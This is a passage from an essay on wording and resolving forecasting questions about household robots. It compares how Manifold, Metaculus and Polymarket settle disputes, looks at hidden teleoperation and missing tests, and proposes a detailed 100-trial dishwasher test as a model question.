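The conflict didn't affect how the market resolved. After the deadline, a trader pointed out that Hazu seemed inactive and asked Manifold's moderators to resolve the market. The trader hadn't found any humanoids working on farms. Optimus wasn't on sale, a Hyundai factory was due to get humanoids only from 2028, and the humanoid Digit was moving containers in a warehouse, a much easier place to work than a muddy field. The trader reasoned that if humanoids were working on farms, we would already have heard about many more in factories. The market resolved NO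 on January 11, 2026.

This was good enough because no robot came close to qualifying. If a company had released its own rice-planting video in December 2025, the moderators would have needed the details that Hazu left out.

### Discretion and missing clauses

The useful clauses so far exclude things anyone can check from public information, such as remote control that the maker advertises. The numerical limits on failure are harder to apply, though they look more rigorous, because they require a log of trials and none of these questions requires a company to publish one. Barnett's household question sets no minimum number of trials, and the cook question's minimum is too small to show whether a robot meets the threshold.

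None of the seven questions in the first table defines an intervention or limits how much a company may tidy a room before the robot starts. The questions that require homes or kitchens don't require an independent person to choose those locations. Metaculus's administrators generally want questions they can settle in about 15 minutes, but here they would have to work out from a cooking video whether the company had picked three kitchens with the same stove.

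Forecasters notice these gaps and allow for them. The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about a robot that costs less than $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. In July 2026 the forecast stood at 74%, and the factors listed as increasing the likelihood included "Resolution criteria uncertainties", falling prices and progress in learning from video. Vague wording can raise the forecast without robots getting cheaper or better at learning if forecasters expect the resolver to be lenient, and nobody can tell how much of the 74% comes from that expectation.

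## Who should decide, and what if nobody runs the test?

Suppose that in December 2028 a company posts an uncut video of its robot loading a stranger's dishwasher and says nobody was steering it. A week later, a former contractor writes that she was steering the robot with a headset from a van outside. The company denies this. Somebody still has to resolve the dishwasher question, and the outcome may depend on which platform hosts it.

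### One dispute, several resolvers

On Manifold, the person who wrote the question uses their own judgment to resolve it, and moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional circumstances. Manifold's guidance lets moderators correct a blatant mistake, one that everyone agrees is wrong under the criteria, but not a poor decision that is still defensible. If it were a contractor's word against a company's, YES and NO would both be defensible, so the author's decision would stand. The author may also have bet on the outcome, and Manifold tells moderators to give an author who gains from an ambiguous resolution the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious.

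On Metaculus, the administrators decide. Instead of resolving a question as YES or NO, they can resolve it as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them. If they couldn't tell whether the contractor was steering, they would probably choose Ambiguous. If everybody agreed that she had clicked once to show the robot where to grip a bowl, and the question didn't define "autonomous", they would probably annul it. Metaculus doesn't score forecasts in either case.

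Administrators also have little time to investigate. Bosse and colleagues found that an expert needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question carefully, even with AI assistance, and those questions were mostly about politics and economics. Their automated resolver, a group of AI agents that search the web, wrongly resolved four of the 100 questions the expert checked. It also recognized only one of the three that needed annulling. Some agents tended to accept search snippets at face value, which would be a serious weakness if the snippets came from a robot maker's press release.

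Metaculus can use a Resolution Council for questions that could be among the most important 1% on the site. The council is one or more people, named in the criteria, who decide on their own authority. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a similar council for AI questions that have no other resolution source. A council with a roboticist on it could interview the contractor and ask the company for its control logs, which record whether each command to the robot came from the policy or a person, but it couldn't force the company to hand them over. Metaculus bars questions from giving resolution authority to question authors or other members of its community.

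Criteria can also name the company as the source. If the question asks whether the company has announced an autonomous run, the answer is YES regardless of the contractor's story. But Metaculus distinguishes questions about what an organization says from questions about the truth, for which the organization's statement is only an acceptable approximation. "According to the manufacturer" could mean either, and the contractor's account matters only if the question is about the truth. A company source works much better for sales, because anyone can check whether Tesla's website is taking orders for Optimus. ClearMarket's copy of Polymarket's Optimus rules also excludes demos.

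### How Polymarket votes on the truth

On Polymarket, the dispute could end in a vote by holders of a digital token issued by UMA, the outside system that settles most of Polymarket's contracts. Under Polymarket's rules, somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody disputes the proposal within two hours, it becomes final. Anyone who disputes it must post a bond of the same size, and a second round then starts with a new proposal. If somebody disputes that one too, the token holders vote after a debate of 24 to 48 hours. The vote takes about 48 hours, and the whole process lasts four to six days.

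The two-hour window protects traders only if somebody is watching, as Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* notes in explaining how a market on a baseball game resolved wrongly. The Optimus contract for June 2026 had only $56 of trading in the 24 hours before ClearMarket recorded it on June 3, so few people would have had a reason to check a proposal. Polymarket's general rules let anybody propose an outcome, but according to ClearMarket, only approved proposers can do so for this contract, which should reduce the risk of a wrong proposal.

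In our dispute, both sides would probably post bonds and the question would go to a vote. Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?* lists four options: No, Yes, Unknown (a 50-50 split) and Too Early. The voters can read the contractor's post and watch the video, but they can't inspect the robot or compel anyone to testify. In July 2026, Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* reported a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's resolution process is open to manipulation. Even if every voter were honest, a vote on hidden teleoperation would be hard to defend because the voters would have so little evidence.

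Polymarket can add a clarification while a market is open, as long as it doesn't change the question's fundamental intent. It did so in June 2026 for a contract that asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31. Strategy had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31 and disclosed the sale on June 1. That day, Polymarket added that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify, and Galaxy reports that the price of a YES share fell below one cent within seconds. The dispute went to a vote, and about 98.6% of the voting power supported NO, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. Coin Insider notes that the same sale counted toward YES in a contract with a June 30 deadline.

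A robot test could easily run into this problem. If an independent laboratory finishes its trials on December 28, 2028 and publishes the results in January, a resolver who follows the Strategy precedent would answer NO even though the robot had already passed.

Vague adjectives cause disputes over resolution even when the events are public. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement satisfied a contract that required "permanent" peace. "Autonomous" is at least as vague, and the relevant facts are usually private. But a company's use of the word doesn't always decide how a question resolves. Tesla launched what it called an autonomous taxi service in Austin in June 2025, yet Fortune (2025) reported that, hours before the deadline, Polymarket's odds of the service meeting the criteria were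 close to zero. Traders evidently expected the resolver to apply the written conditions.

Polymarket's procedure may also change before 2028. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that a new system, tentatively planned for new markets from November 2, 2026, can use UMA, Chainlink (a data service) or other sources. A different source would help with a price or a sports score, but it still wouldn't show whether a person was operating the robot remotely.

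### Which evidence should count most

The table ranks the evidence a resolver might receive for a claim that a robot works reliably without an operator, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | What it establishes about a hidden operator | What it establishes about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Edited video | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, since the maker can cut them |
| Company statement | A specific denial that others may later disprove | A success rate, if the company counted every trial |
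| Uncut footage | No visible operator, but perhaps one out of frame | Every visible failure during the recording, but none before it |
| Customer reports | Little, unless the robot signals remote control | Jobs the owner had to redo, but rarely a reliable rate |
| Control logs | Who sent each command, if the logs are complete | Stoppages and interventions, but not whether a plate is clean |
| Peer-reviewed study | As much as the authors checked and reported | A rate under stated conditions, if they report every trial |
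| Independent trial | Strong evidence against one, if testers control the network | A rate for the homes and tasks tested |

The order can change with the question in dispute. An edited video is better evidence than a bare statement that the hardware is physically capable of a task. Complete logs would be better evidence in the dispute about the van than reports from a hundred happy customers, but the customers would be better at noticing greasy plates.

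The maker normally keeps the logs, so a spreadsheet it sends to the resolver after a dispute is no more independent than a company statement. Logs are much stronger evidence if an outsider collects them during the trial, or if the company deposits them with a third party each day, before it knows which runs people will question.

I'd expect some readers to put the peer-reviewed study at the top.

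Peer reviewers usually judge a manuscript without watching the robot, and the authors often work for the robot's maker. Reviewers can notice a missing trial count or a faulty calculation, but are unlikely to discover an operator whom the authors chose not to mention. Independent testers can cut the robot's internet connection, search for other radio links, choose the dishes and record every failure. If they then published the trial in a peer-reviewed journal, that would be better than either peer review or independent testing alone.

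Evidence can also arrive after the question has resolved. Metaculus may change a resolution it finds was wrong "given the information available at the time". This wording doesn't clearly cover an operator who confesses two years later, although the question's text can provide for a second resolution. On Polymarket, traders can redeem winning shares for $1 each once a market resolves, so a late confession would probably not help traders who lost.

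### The robot that nobody tested

All of this assumes there is evidence to judge. A robot may be able to meet strict criteria by 2028 without anyone proving it. Its maker may prefer to spend the money on another video, or may fear that a public test will show a success rate of 88%. The maker may also run the test and keep the result private.

Let c be the probability that a capable robot exists by the deadline. Let t be the probability that, if one exists, somebody tests it, publishes the result in time and satisfies the resolver. Ignoring false YES resolutions,

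P(YES) = c × t.

If c is 60% and t is 50%, the forecast should be 30%. These forecasters think the robot is more likely than not to exist, but a reader who sees "30%" under the title "Will a robot be able to load a dishwasher reliably?" will probably conclude that they doubt it. A t of about 50% doesn't require much pessimism about testing. If the test depends on three steps with an 80% chance each, t is 51%.

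The scoring rule discourages forecasters from correcting this impression. If the true chance of YES is 30%, a forecaster who enters 60% to express confidence in the robot will score worse on average than one who enters 30%, by (0.6 − 0.3)², or 0.09 Brier points.

Changes in the forecast are just as hard to interpret. A rise from 30% to 45% could mean that c has gone from 60% to 90%, which would be major news about robotics, or that t has gone from 50% to 75% because a foundation has offered to pay for a test. The resolution is ambiguous too. After a NO, the probability that a capable robot exists is

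c(1 − t) / (1 − ct) = 0.3 / 0.7,

or about 43%. Anyone who counts that NO as a failed prediction about technology has a good chance of being wrong.

The chance of a false YES resolution adds to the forecast. If there is a 10% chance that a misleading video satisfies the resolver when no capable robot exists, the forecast rises by four points, to 34%. Stricter evidence rules reduce that risk, but they also make the test more expensive and so lower t. Requiring an independent trial in 50 homes may nearly eliminate false YES resolutions, but it may also make a NO almost certain because nobody is likely to run the trial.

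### Paying for a test

The most direct remedy is to fund the test before the question opens. A team that visits one home per working day could cover 50 homes in ten weeks. Funding the test in advance also suits Metaculus, which favors resolution through third-party publications or its administrators' discretion, according to its checklist.

A maker can refuse to take part, however. Testers can then buy the robot if it is on sale and the terms of sale allow testing, but they can't buy a laboratory prototype. An organizer could instead pay makers to participate whatever the result, which would help if they were put off by the cost but not if they feared embarrassment.

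Forecasters could instead predict whether the robot will pass if somebody tests it. Metaculus supports such conditional questions and annuls them if the condition isn't met. But makers with good robots are more likely to agree to a test. Suppose c is 60%, and the chance of a test is 80% if a capable robot exists and 20% if not. If the test is always accurate, the chance of a pass among tests that happen is 0.48/0.56, or about 86%. The conditional forecast would then overstate c by as much as 26 points. Buying the robots and choosing them by lot would remove most of this bias.

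### Asking a panel whether the robot would pass

If no test has settled the question, a panel of experts can judge whether the best robot available at the deadline would pass the specified trials. The panel could require, say, 90% confidence before answering YES.

One objection is that people would then be forecasting the panel's opinion, and the panel may have watched the same misleading videos as everyone else. It also can't assess a robot that a company has kept secret. These are weaknesses, but the panel should be compared with a rule that treats every untested robot as a failure. Suppose the panel recognizes a capable robot 85% of the time and wrongly says YES 10% of the time when no robot is capable. If c is 60%, the chance of YES is 55% with the panel, much closer to c than the 30% under that rule. After a NO, the chance that a capable robot exists is 20% with the panel, compared with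 43% under the rule.

Those error rates are invented, and nobody knows how well roboticists would do. Panel members could make fewer errors by operating the robots themselves and reading the logs. They should also disclose any ties to the makers.

### Defaults and ambiguous outcomes

The easiest remedy is to resolve the question NO unless published evidence meets the criteria by a stated date, which is roughly how the Optimus contract works. In some circumstances, Metaculus accepts questions that put a heavy burden of proof on YES, provided that both answers have a clear route to resolution. A default NO doesn't show whether the robot was incapable of the task or nobody tested it, but an accurate title can prevent most of the confusion. If the title is "Will anyone publicly demonstrate...?", readers can see that a 30% forecast depends partly on whether anyone will publicize a demonstration.

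Resolving a question as Ambiguous when nobody runs the test can make the forecast uninformative, even though it seems fairer because nobody loses points over missing evidence. If the question resolves YES after a successful test and Ambiguous otherwise, only a YES is scored, so the best forecast is close to 100% however bad the robots are. For this reason, Metaculus warns against questions that can realistically end only in YES or annulment. Ambiguous works better when evidence conflicts, such as when the contractor and the company give different accounts, than when evidence is missing.

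Even then, the option to cancel a market gives the losing side a reason to argue that the facts are unclear. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a discussion among Manifold users, one participant treats a trader's demand for cancellation as a strong sign that the market shouldn't be cancelled. Polymarket's 50-50 option can make prices misleading. If YES has a 30% chance and a 50-50 resolution has a 20% chance, a YES share is worth 40 cents, and an outsider may read that price as a 40% chance of YES.

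A resolver could also settle the question at a probability. A contributor to *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends this for markets whose author has disappeared, and Manifold permits partial resolutions with a good justification. If a panel thought there was a 70% chance that nobody was steering from the van, the market would pay 70% to YES. The contributor acknowledges that using the market's own price would invite manipulation, so a panel's estimate or a price from before the dispute would be safer.

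### Two questions instead of one

The remaining option is to publish two questions. The first resolves YES if a robot passes a specified public test by the deadline, and NO otherwise. For the second, a panel judges whether any robot could have passed. Forecasts of 30% and 60% would mean that forecasters are fairly optimistic about the technology and think a capable robot, if one exists, has about an even chance of passing the test. If someone then funds the test, the first forecast should rise and the second should stay about the same.

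The pair costs more to run, and the capability question has all the panel's faults. But the public test provides a partial check on the panel. If panel members write down their verdicts before the test results come out, everyone can see how often experts who watched the videos and read the logs were right about the dishes.

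## What would a well-posed question say?

"Will a robot load a dishwasher by the end of 2028?" leaves ten things for the resolver to decide. The rewrite below settles them in advance. It is a proposal that no platform has adopted as a standard. Its numbers could reasonably be different, but any question of this kind needs a rule on each point.

### The finished job and who may help

The original question doesn't define a load, so a company could choose an easy one. Figure's January run used plastic dishes, as The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out, and no forks or knives.

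A well-posed question would replace "load a dishwasher" with "A load is at least 15 used items, including glass, ceramic and at least five pieces of cutlery. After one instruction, a physical robot must put the whole load into the home's own dishwasher, add detergent and start a wash cycle. The spray must be able to reach the dirty side of every item, and no item may block the spray arms."

The word "physical" excludes software that loads a simulated dishwasher, as in Composo's *DishwasherBench*, a test for language models. The testers check where the dishes are, not how clean they come out, because an old dishwasher can leave a well-placed plate dirty.

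The original question also has no rule on human help, which can be very brief. According to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*, a remote operator may take over Weave's laundry robot Isaac 0 for a correction of five to ten seconds, and a load takes 30 to 90 minutes. Ten seconds is about 0.2% of a 90-minute load, so such a correction would barely count toward a limit on the share of working time, even though it is long enough to catch a glass that is about to fall.

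The original question has no rule on human intervention. A well-posed version would include one: "From the instruction until the wash cycle starts, nobody may control, advise or physically help the robot. Anyone may stop it for safety. A breach of this rule or a safety stop makes the trial a failure."

The rule covers help from people, not from remote computers. Epoch AI reports that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's software to help them track their own progress. A total ban on internet access would disqualify a robot for using that software.

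### One hundred trials in twenty homes

One success would satisfy the original question, in any kitchen the company liked. The next two clauses change both.

A well-posed question would replace "a robot" with specific test conditions: "The robot makes 100 counted trials and fails at most five. The company may use several identical robots but may not change the policy during the test. Between trials, people may reset the kitchen and recharge the robot. The testers may repeat a trial only if something unrelated to the robot stopped it, such as a power cut, and must report this. Each company may start one test per calendar year and must announce it beforehand."

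> Before: "a dishwasher"
>
> After: "The robot does five trials in each of 20 occupied homes. It has never worked in these homes, and its training data contains nothing recorded there. The testers draw the homes by lot from a list after the company freezes the policy. The company may exclude up to a quarter of the list before the draw. Every trial uses the household's own dishes in a new arrangement, and the racks start half full in two of the five trials in each home."

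The clause includes half-full racks because Epoch AI found that nobody had compared how robots handle nearly empty and nearly full dishwashers. The test takes four weeks at one home per working day.

If the trials are independent, the chance of passing is the binomial probability of five or fewer failures in 100. For a robot that fails each trial with probability q, that is the sum of C(100, k) qᵏ (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ for k from 0 to 5. The first column of results below gives this probability, and the other two allow for correlation ρ between trials in the same home.

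| True success rate | Independent trials | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | over 99.9% | 98% | 98% |
| 95% | 62% | 61% | 74% |
| 90% | 6% | 16% | 39% |
| 80% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 7% |

Trials in one home are unlikely to be independent, because many starting conditions stay the same from one trial to the next, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that success depends heavily on those conditions. If failures are concentrated in a few difficult homes, the result depends on how many of those homes are in the sample. A 90% robot is then more likely to pass because the sample happens to include few of them, and its chance of passing rises from 6% to 16% at ρ = 0.3. (The ρ = 0.3 column assumes that success rates vary between homes according to a beta distribution.) The 95% robot is hardly affected at ρ = 0.3, because its expected number of failures is exactly the five permitted.

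At ρ = 1, a robot can pass while being useless in one home out of 20. An extra rule allowing at most two failures in any home would prevent this. It would lower the chance of passing by less than one percentage point for a robot that succeeds 95% of the time and whose failures are independent. The proposal leaves the rule out to keep the reliability clause to a single number, but someone who cares about the worst homes should add it.

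If trials are independent, 95 successes out of 100 also support a true success rate of only about 90%, by the one-sided 95% lower bound. A lucky pass becomes more likely with more entrants. If ten companies each enter a robot with a 90% success rate, there is a 45% chance that at least one passes, even with independent trials. Permitting only two failures would cut that to about 2%, but a robot with a 95% success rate would then pass only 12% of the time. Allowing five failures is a compromise between passing weaker robots and failing good ones.

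### Preparation, time and damage

People prepare their homes even when no company asks them to. Before the cleaning company Tau's robots arrived, a MarketWatch reporter put away her mail and taped paper over her photographs for privacy. A test should allow households to do this, but not to clear the counter for the robot.

The original question has no rule about preparation. The revised version says, "Before the first trial in a home, the company has one hour to unpack the robot, let it map the rooms and tell it where the detergent is. Nobody may move furniture or dishes to make the task easier, or train the policy on data from the home. Households may put away private belongings."

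A time limit set as a fixed number of minutes is simpler than one set as a multiple of human speed, which would require timing a person in every home. Epoch AI argues that a household robot could be five times slower than a person without losing its value if it works while the owner is out. A one-hour limit is more generous than that for a job that takes a person five or ten minutes.

> Before: no rule
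>
> After: "Each trial lasts at most 60 minutes."

A robot can put every dish in the right place and still leave the kitchen in a worse state. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarizes a reporter's two bookings with Tau. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over, mistakes that a rule about dishes would miss. People were piloting Tau's robots, so this isn't evidence about what an autonomous policy would do.

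The original question has no rule about damage, mess or injury, so the revised version adds one: "A trial fails if the robot breaks anything, or leaves anything spilled, knocked over or running. A robot that injures a person or an animal fails the whole test."

The injury rule excludes only obviously dangerous robots. A robot that hurt someone once in every 100 loads, on average, would cause three or four injuries a year in a household that ran one load a day, yet it would have a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without an injury.

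### Evidence, resolver and deadline

Bosse and colleagues warned their question-writing system against depending on a one-off report that may never appear. This proposal depends on one, so somebody should fund the test before the question opens. The proposal can at least make the report easy to find and check.

The original question has no rule for how the test is run and verified. A well-posed version would include this one: "An organization with no financial stake in the result runs the test and verifies that nobody can send the robot commands. It publishes the outcome of every trial and keeps uncut video for the resolver. Another independent test also counts if it is at least as strict on every point."

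The testers keep the video because few households would want footage of their kitchens published online. If the policy runs on a company's server, verifying that no person is controlling the robot requires a tester at the other end of the connection or full access to the server's logs.

Metaculus's administrators can't watch up to 100 hours of dishwashing, so the proposal limits what they have to decide.

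The original question has no rule for who decides the outcome. A well-posed version would include one: "Metaculus's administrators resolve the question from the published results. They accept the testers' verdict on each trial unless they find that the testers broke these rules."

The last change adds a starting date and a deadline for publishing the results. It also has to make a NO easy to establish. Bosse and colleagues found that their automated resolvers struggled to confirm that an obscure event had not happened, because finding no reports of an event doesn't prove that it didn't occur. Requiring somebody to post the results in one known place solves this.

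> Before: "by the end of 2028"
>
> After: "All trials take place between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2028 (UTC), and someone links to the published results in this question's comments by March 31, 2029 (UTC). Otherwise the question resolves NO, including if nobody runs a test."

### The complete question

> *Before January 1, 2029, will a robot publicly pass a 100-trial dishwasher test in 20 unfamiliar homes?*
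>
> This question resolves YES if a robot passes the test below, which requires it to load dishwashers in 20 homes that are new to it, five times in each, with no human help and at most five failures.
>
> 1. Task: A load is at least 15 used items, including glass, ceramic and at least five pieces of cutlery. After one instruction, a physical robot must put the whole load into the home's own dishwasher, add detergent and start a wash cycle. The spray must be able to reach the dirty side of every item, and no item may block the spray arms.
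> 2. Human help: From the instruction until the wash cycle starts, nobody may control, advise or physically help the robot. Anyone may stop it for safety. The trial fails if anyone helps or stops the robot.
> 3. Trials: The robot makes 100 counted trials and fails at most five. The company may use several identical robots but may not change the policy during the test. Between trials, people may reset the kitchen and recharge the robot. The testers may repeat a trial only if something unrelated to the robot stopped it, such as a power cut, and must report this. Each company may start one test per calendar year and must announce it first.
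> 4. Homes and objects: The trials take place in 20 occupied homes, five in each. The robot has never worked in these homes, and its training data contains nothing recorded there. The testers draw the homes by lot from a list after the company freezes the policy. Before the draw, the company may exclude up to a quarter of the list. Every trial uses the household's own dishes in a new arrangement, and in two of the five trials in each home, the racks start half full.
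> 5. Preparation: Before the first trial in a home, the company has one hour to unpack the robot, let it map the rooms and tell it where the detergent is. Nobody may move furniture or dishes to make the task easier, or train the policy on data from the home. Households may put away private belongings.
> 6. Time: Each trial lasts at most 60 minutes.
> 7. Damage: A trial fails if the robot breaks anything, or leaves anything spilled, knocked over or running. A robot that injures a person or an animal fails the whole test.
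> 8. Evidence: An organization with no financial stake in the result runs the test and verifies that nobody can send the robot commands. It publishes the outcome of every trial and keeps uncut video for the resolver. Another independent test also counts if it is at least as strict on every point.
> 9. Resolver: Metaculus's administrators resolve the question from the published results. They accept the testers' verdict on each trial unless they find that the testers broke these rules.
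> 10. Deadline: All trials take place between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2028 (UTC), and somebody posts a link to the published results in this question's comments by March 31, 2029 (UTC). Otherwise the question resolves NO, even if nobody runs a test.

### Four claims that would fall short

Tau's robot loads and empties dishwashers in customers' homes with a remote operator's help, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα*, a Greek report based on Reuters. Tau told MIT Technology Review that it had completed a couple of hundred cleanings, so the robot has probably worked in enough homes to satisfy clause 4. But it fails clause 2, because every load done with an operator's help counts as a failed trial.

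An edited company video fails clause 8 because the company selected the footage and no independent tester recorded the failures. The resolver doesn't need to check the other clauses, even though the robot in the video might pass the test.

A single uncut success does not satisfy clause 3, which requires 95 successes in 100 trials. Even if Figure's account of its January run is accurate, the run was only one trial in one kitchen, with plastic dishes and no cutlery, and it took place almost a year before the period in clause 10 begins.

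DYNA Robotics' day of napkin folding comes closer. The robot worked without interventions, and its success rate was well above the threshold in clause 3, but the demonstration fails clause 1 because napkins aren't dishes. If the robot had loaded 850 identical plates into one machine instead, it would have failed clause 4.

### Other subjects, other clauses

In a factory, the company can arrange the workplace around the robot, so clauses 4 and 5 are mostly unnecessary. Reliability has to be higher, and trials are easy to run. Epoch AI reports that the battery maker CATL uses humanoids to insert connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. A question about this could require 2,000 consecutive insertions on a working production line with at most ten failures. A robot with a 99% success rate would pass only about 1% of the time, while one with a 99.8% success rate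 would nearly always pass. The robot would have to keep up with the line, and a damaged pack found later would count as a failure. Workers could still bring parts to the robot, as they would for a person.

A question about sales doesn't need to specify trials or homes, but it does need to define what counts as an offer. For example, "Before January 1, 2029, will any adult in the United States be able to order, for delivery within 30 days, a robot whose maker advertises that it loads dishwashers without a remote operator?" A resolver can check this on an order page. The question should also exclude prototypes, or at least mention them. According to New Atlas, Weave took preorders for Isaac 0 while labeling it an "early-release prototype".

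A question about first physical possibility needs only one success, so it can drop the failure limit, the 20 homes and the hour. The rules on human help and evidence should become stricter, since a single faked or teleoperated run would resolve the question wrongly. The question also needs a task that no robot has done. When Epoch AI published its review, no robot had attempted to connect at least three types of cable inside a standard desktop computer. Epoch AI's definition of success suits a forecasting question well because the computer has to boot and work normally afterwards.

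### A series of thresholds

A single strict question gives little information if almost everyone expects NO. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* calls this failed parameter tuning, meaning that the question's author has set a number at a value that leaves little uncertainty. Nobody knows today which threshold will be uncertain in 2028, so it is safer to ask about several. Metaculus recommends the same approach for vague subjects such as the decline of the United States, which it would split into questions about GDP rank, the reserve currency and public debt.

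One dishwasher test can settle the whole series. Only the number of permitted failures changes. The forecasts in the last column are invented.

| Question | A pass is about 50% likely at a true success rate of | A bare pass supports | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will anyone complete the test and publish the results? | – | – | 50% |
| At most 50 failures | 50% | 41% | 45% |
| At most 20 failures | 79% | 72% | 35% |
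| At most 5 failures | 94% | 90% | 15% |
| At most 1 failure | 98% | 95% | 5% |

Readers can learn much more from these forecasts than from the strict question's 15% alone. Subtracting neighboring rows gives a 20% chance that the best published result will have between six and 20 failures. Dividing 15% by 50% gives a 30% chance that a robot passes the strict version if somebody publishes a test, although companies with good robots are more likely to agree to one. Comparing the rows also helps to explain why forecasts change. If a foundation offers to pay for the test, every forecast should rise by a similar proportion, whereas if robots improve, the strict rows should rise the most and the first row may barely move.

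Rethink Priorities warns that several similar questions can spread forecasters' attention too thin, though it adds that a second one takes much less work than the first. The outcomes also depend on each other. If nobody runs a test, all five resolve NO, so a platform that scores them as five separate questions would count one piece of luck five times. Averaging the five scores into one would fix that.

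### What the extra precision costs

A question with ten clauses will put some people off. Rethink Priorities notes that people on a platform like Metaculus take part mainly because a question interests them or because they want to help, and a very precise question that nobody answers is useless. Metaculus advises moving the tedious parts into fine print. The model question therefore starts with a summary of its main requirements, and most forecasters could make a reasonable first estimate from that alone.

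A short, vague question isn't necessarily less work. Rethink Priorities considers guessing how an arbiter will read a question less interesting than predicting the event. If a platform accepts only one paragraph, the question should keep its rules on human help, trials, homes and the default outcome, while the time limit could be cut first.

In a discussion of *Systematizing Epistemics*, a LessWrong post about resolving forecasts, one contributor argues that settling corner cases in advance can make a question worse even as it becomes less ambiguous. The example is a rule to use the last available figure if a data series ends. Clause 10 has the same fault. "NO, even if nobody runs a test" is clear, but it makes the forecast depend partly on funding, and the first question in the series measures how much.

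Publishing the test in advance also encourages companies to train for it. Goodhart's law, which Rethink Priorities discusses, holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. That would be a serious problem if the test used one kitchen and a known set of plates. To prepare for this test, a company would mostly have to make its robot good at loading many kinds of dishwasher in many homes, which customers would also want. It might still ignore large pans if it expected testers to choose few of them, so the testers should keep the loads secret.

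The objection about the spirit of the question is harder to answer. Rethink Priorities describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch happened, but the market resolved NO because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never gave it. The dishwasher question could go wrong in the same way if a robot passed an otherwise excellent test in only 19 homes. Clause 8 accepts other tests only if they are at least as strict, and this one would not be.

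An arbiter with wide discretion could accept that test and reject a YES that met every clause through some trick. Rethink Priorities sees a trade-off here, and thinks some ambiguity can help if forecasters trust the arbiter. But for hidden teleoperation and uncounted failures, an arbiter's judgment is a poor substitute for records that someone was required to keep during the trials. Judgment is better used before the question opens. Rethink Priorities mentions that Polymarket has paid bounties of hundreds of dollars to people who found flaws in its criteria. A few robotics engineers would probably find some in these ten clauses.
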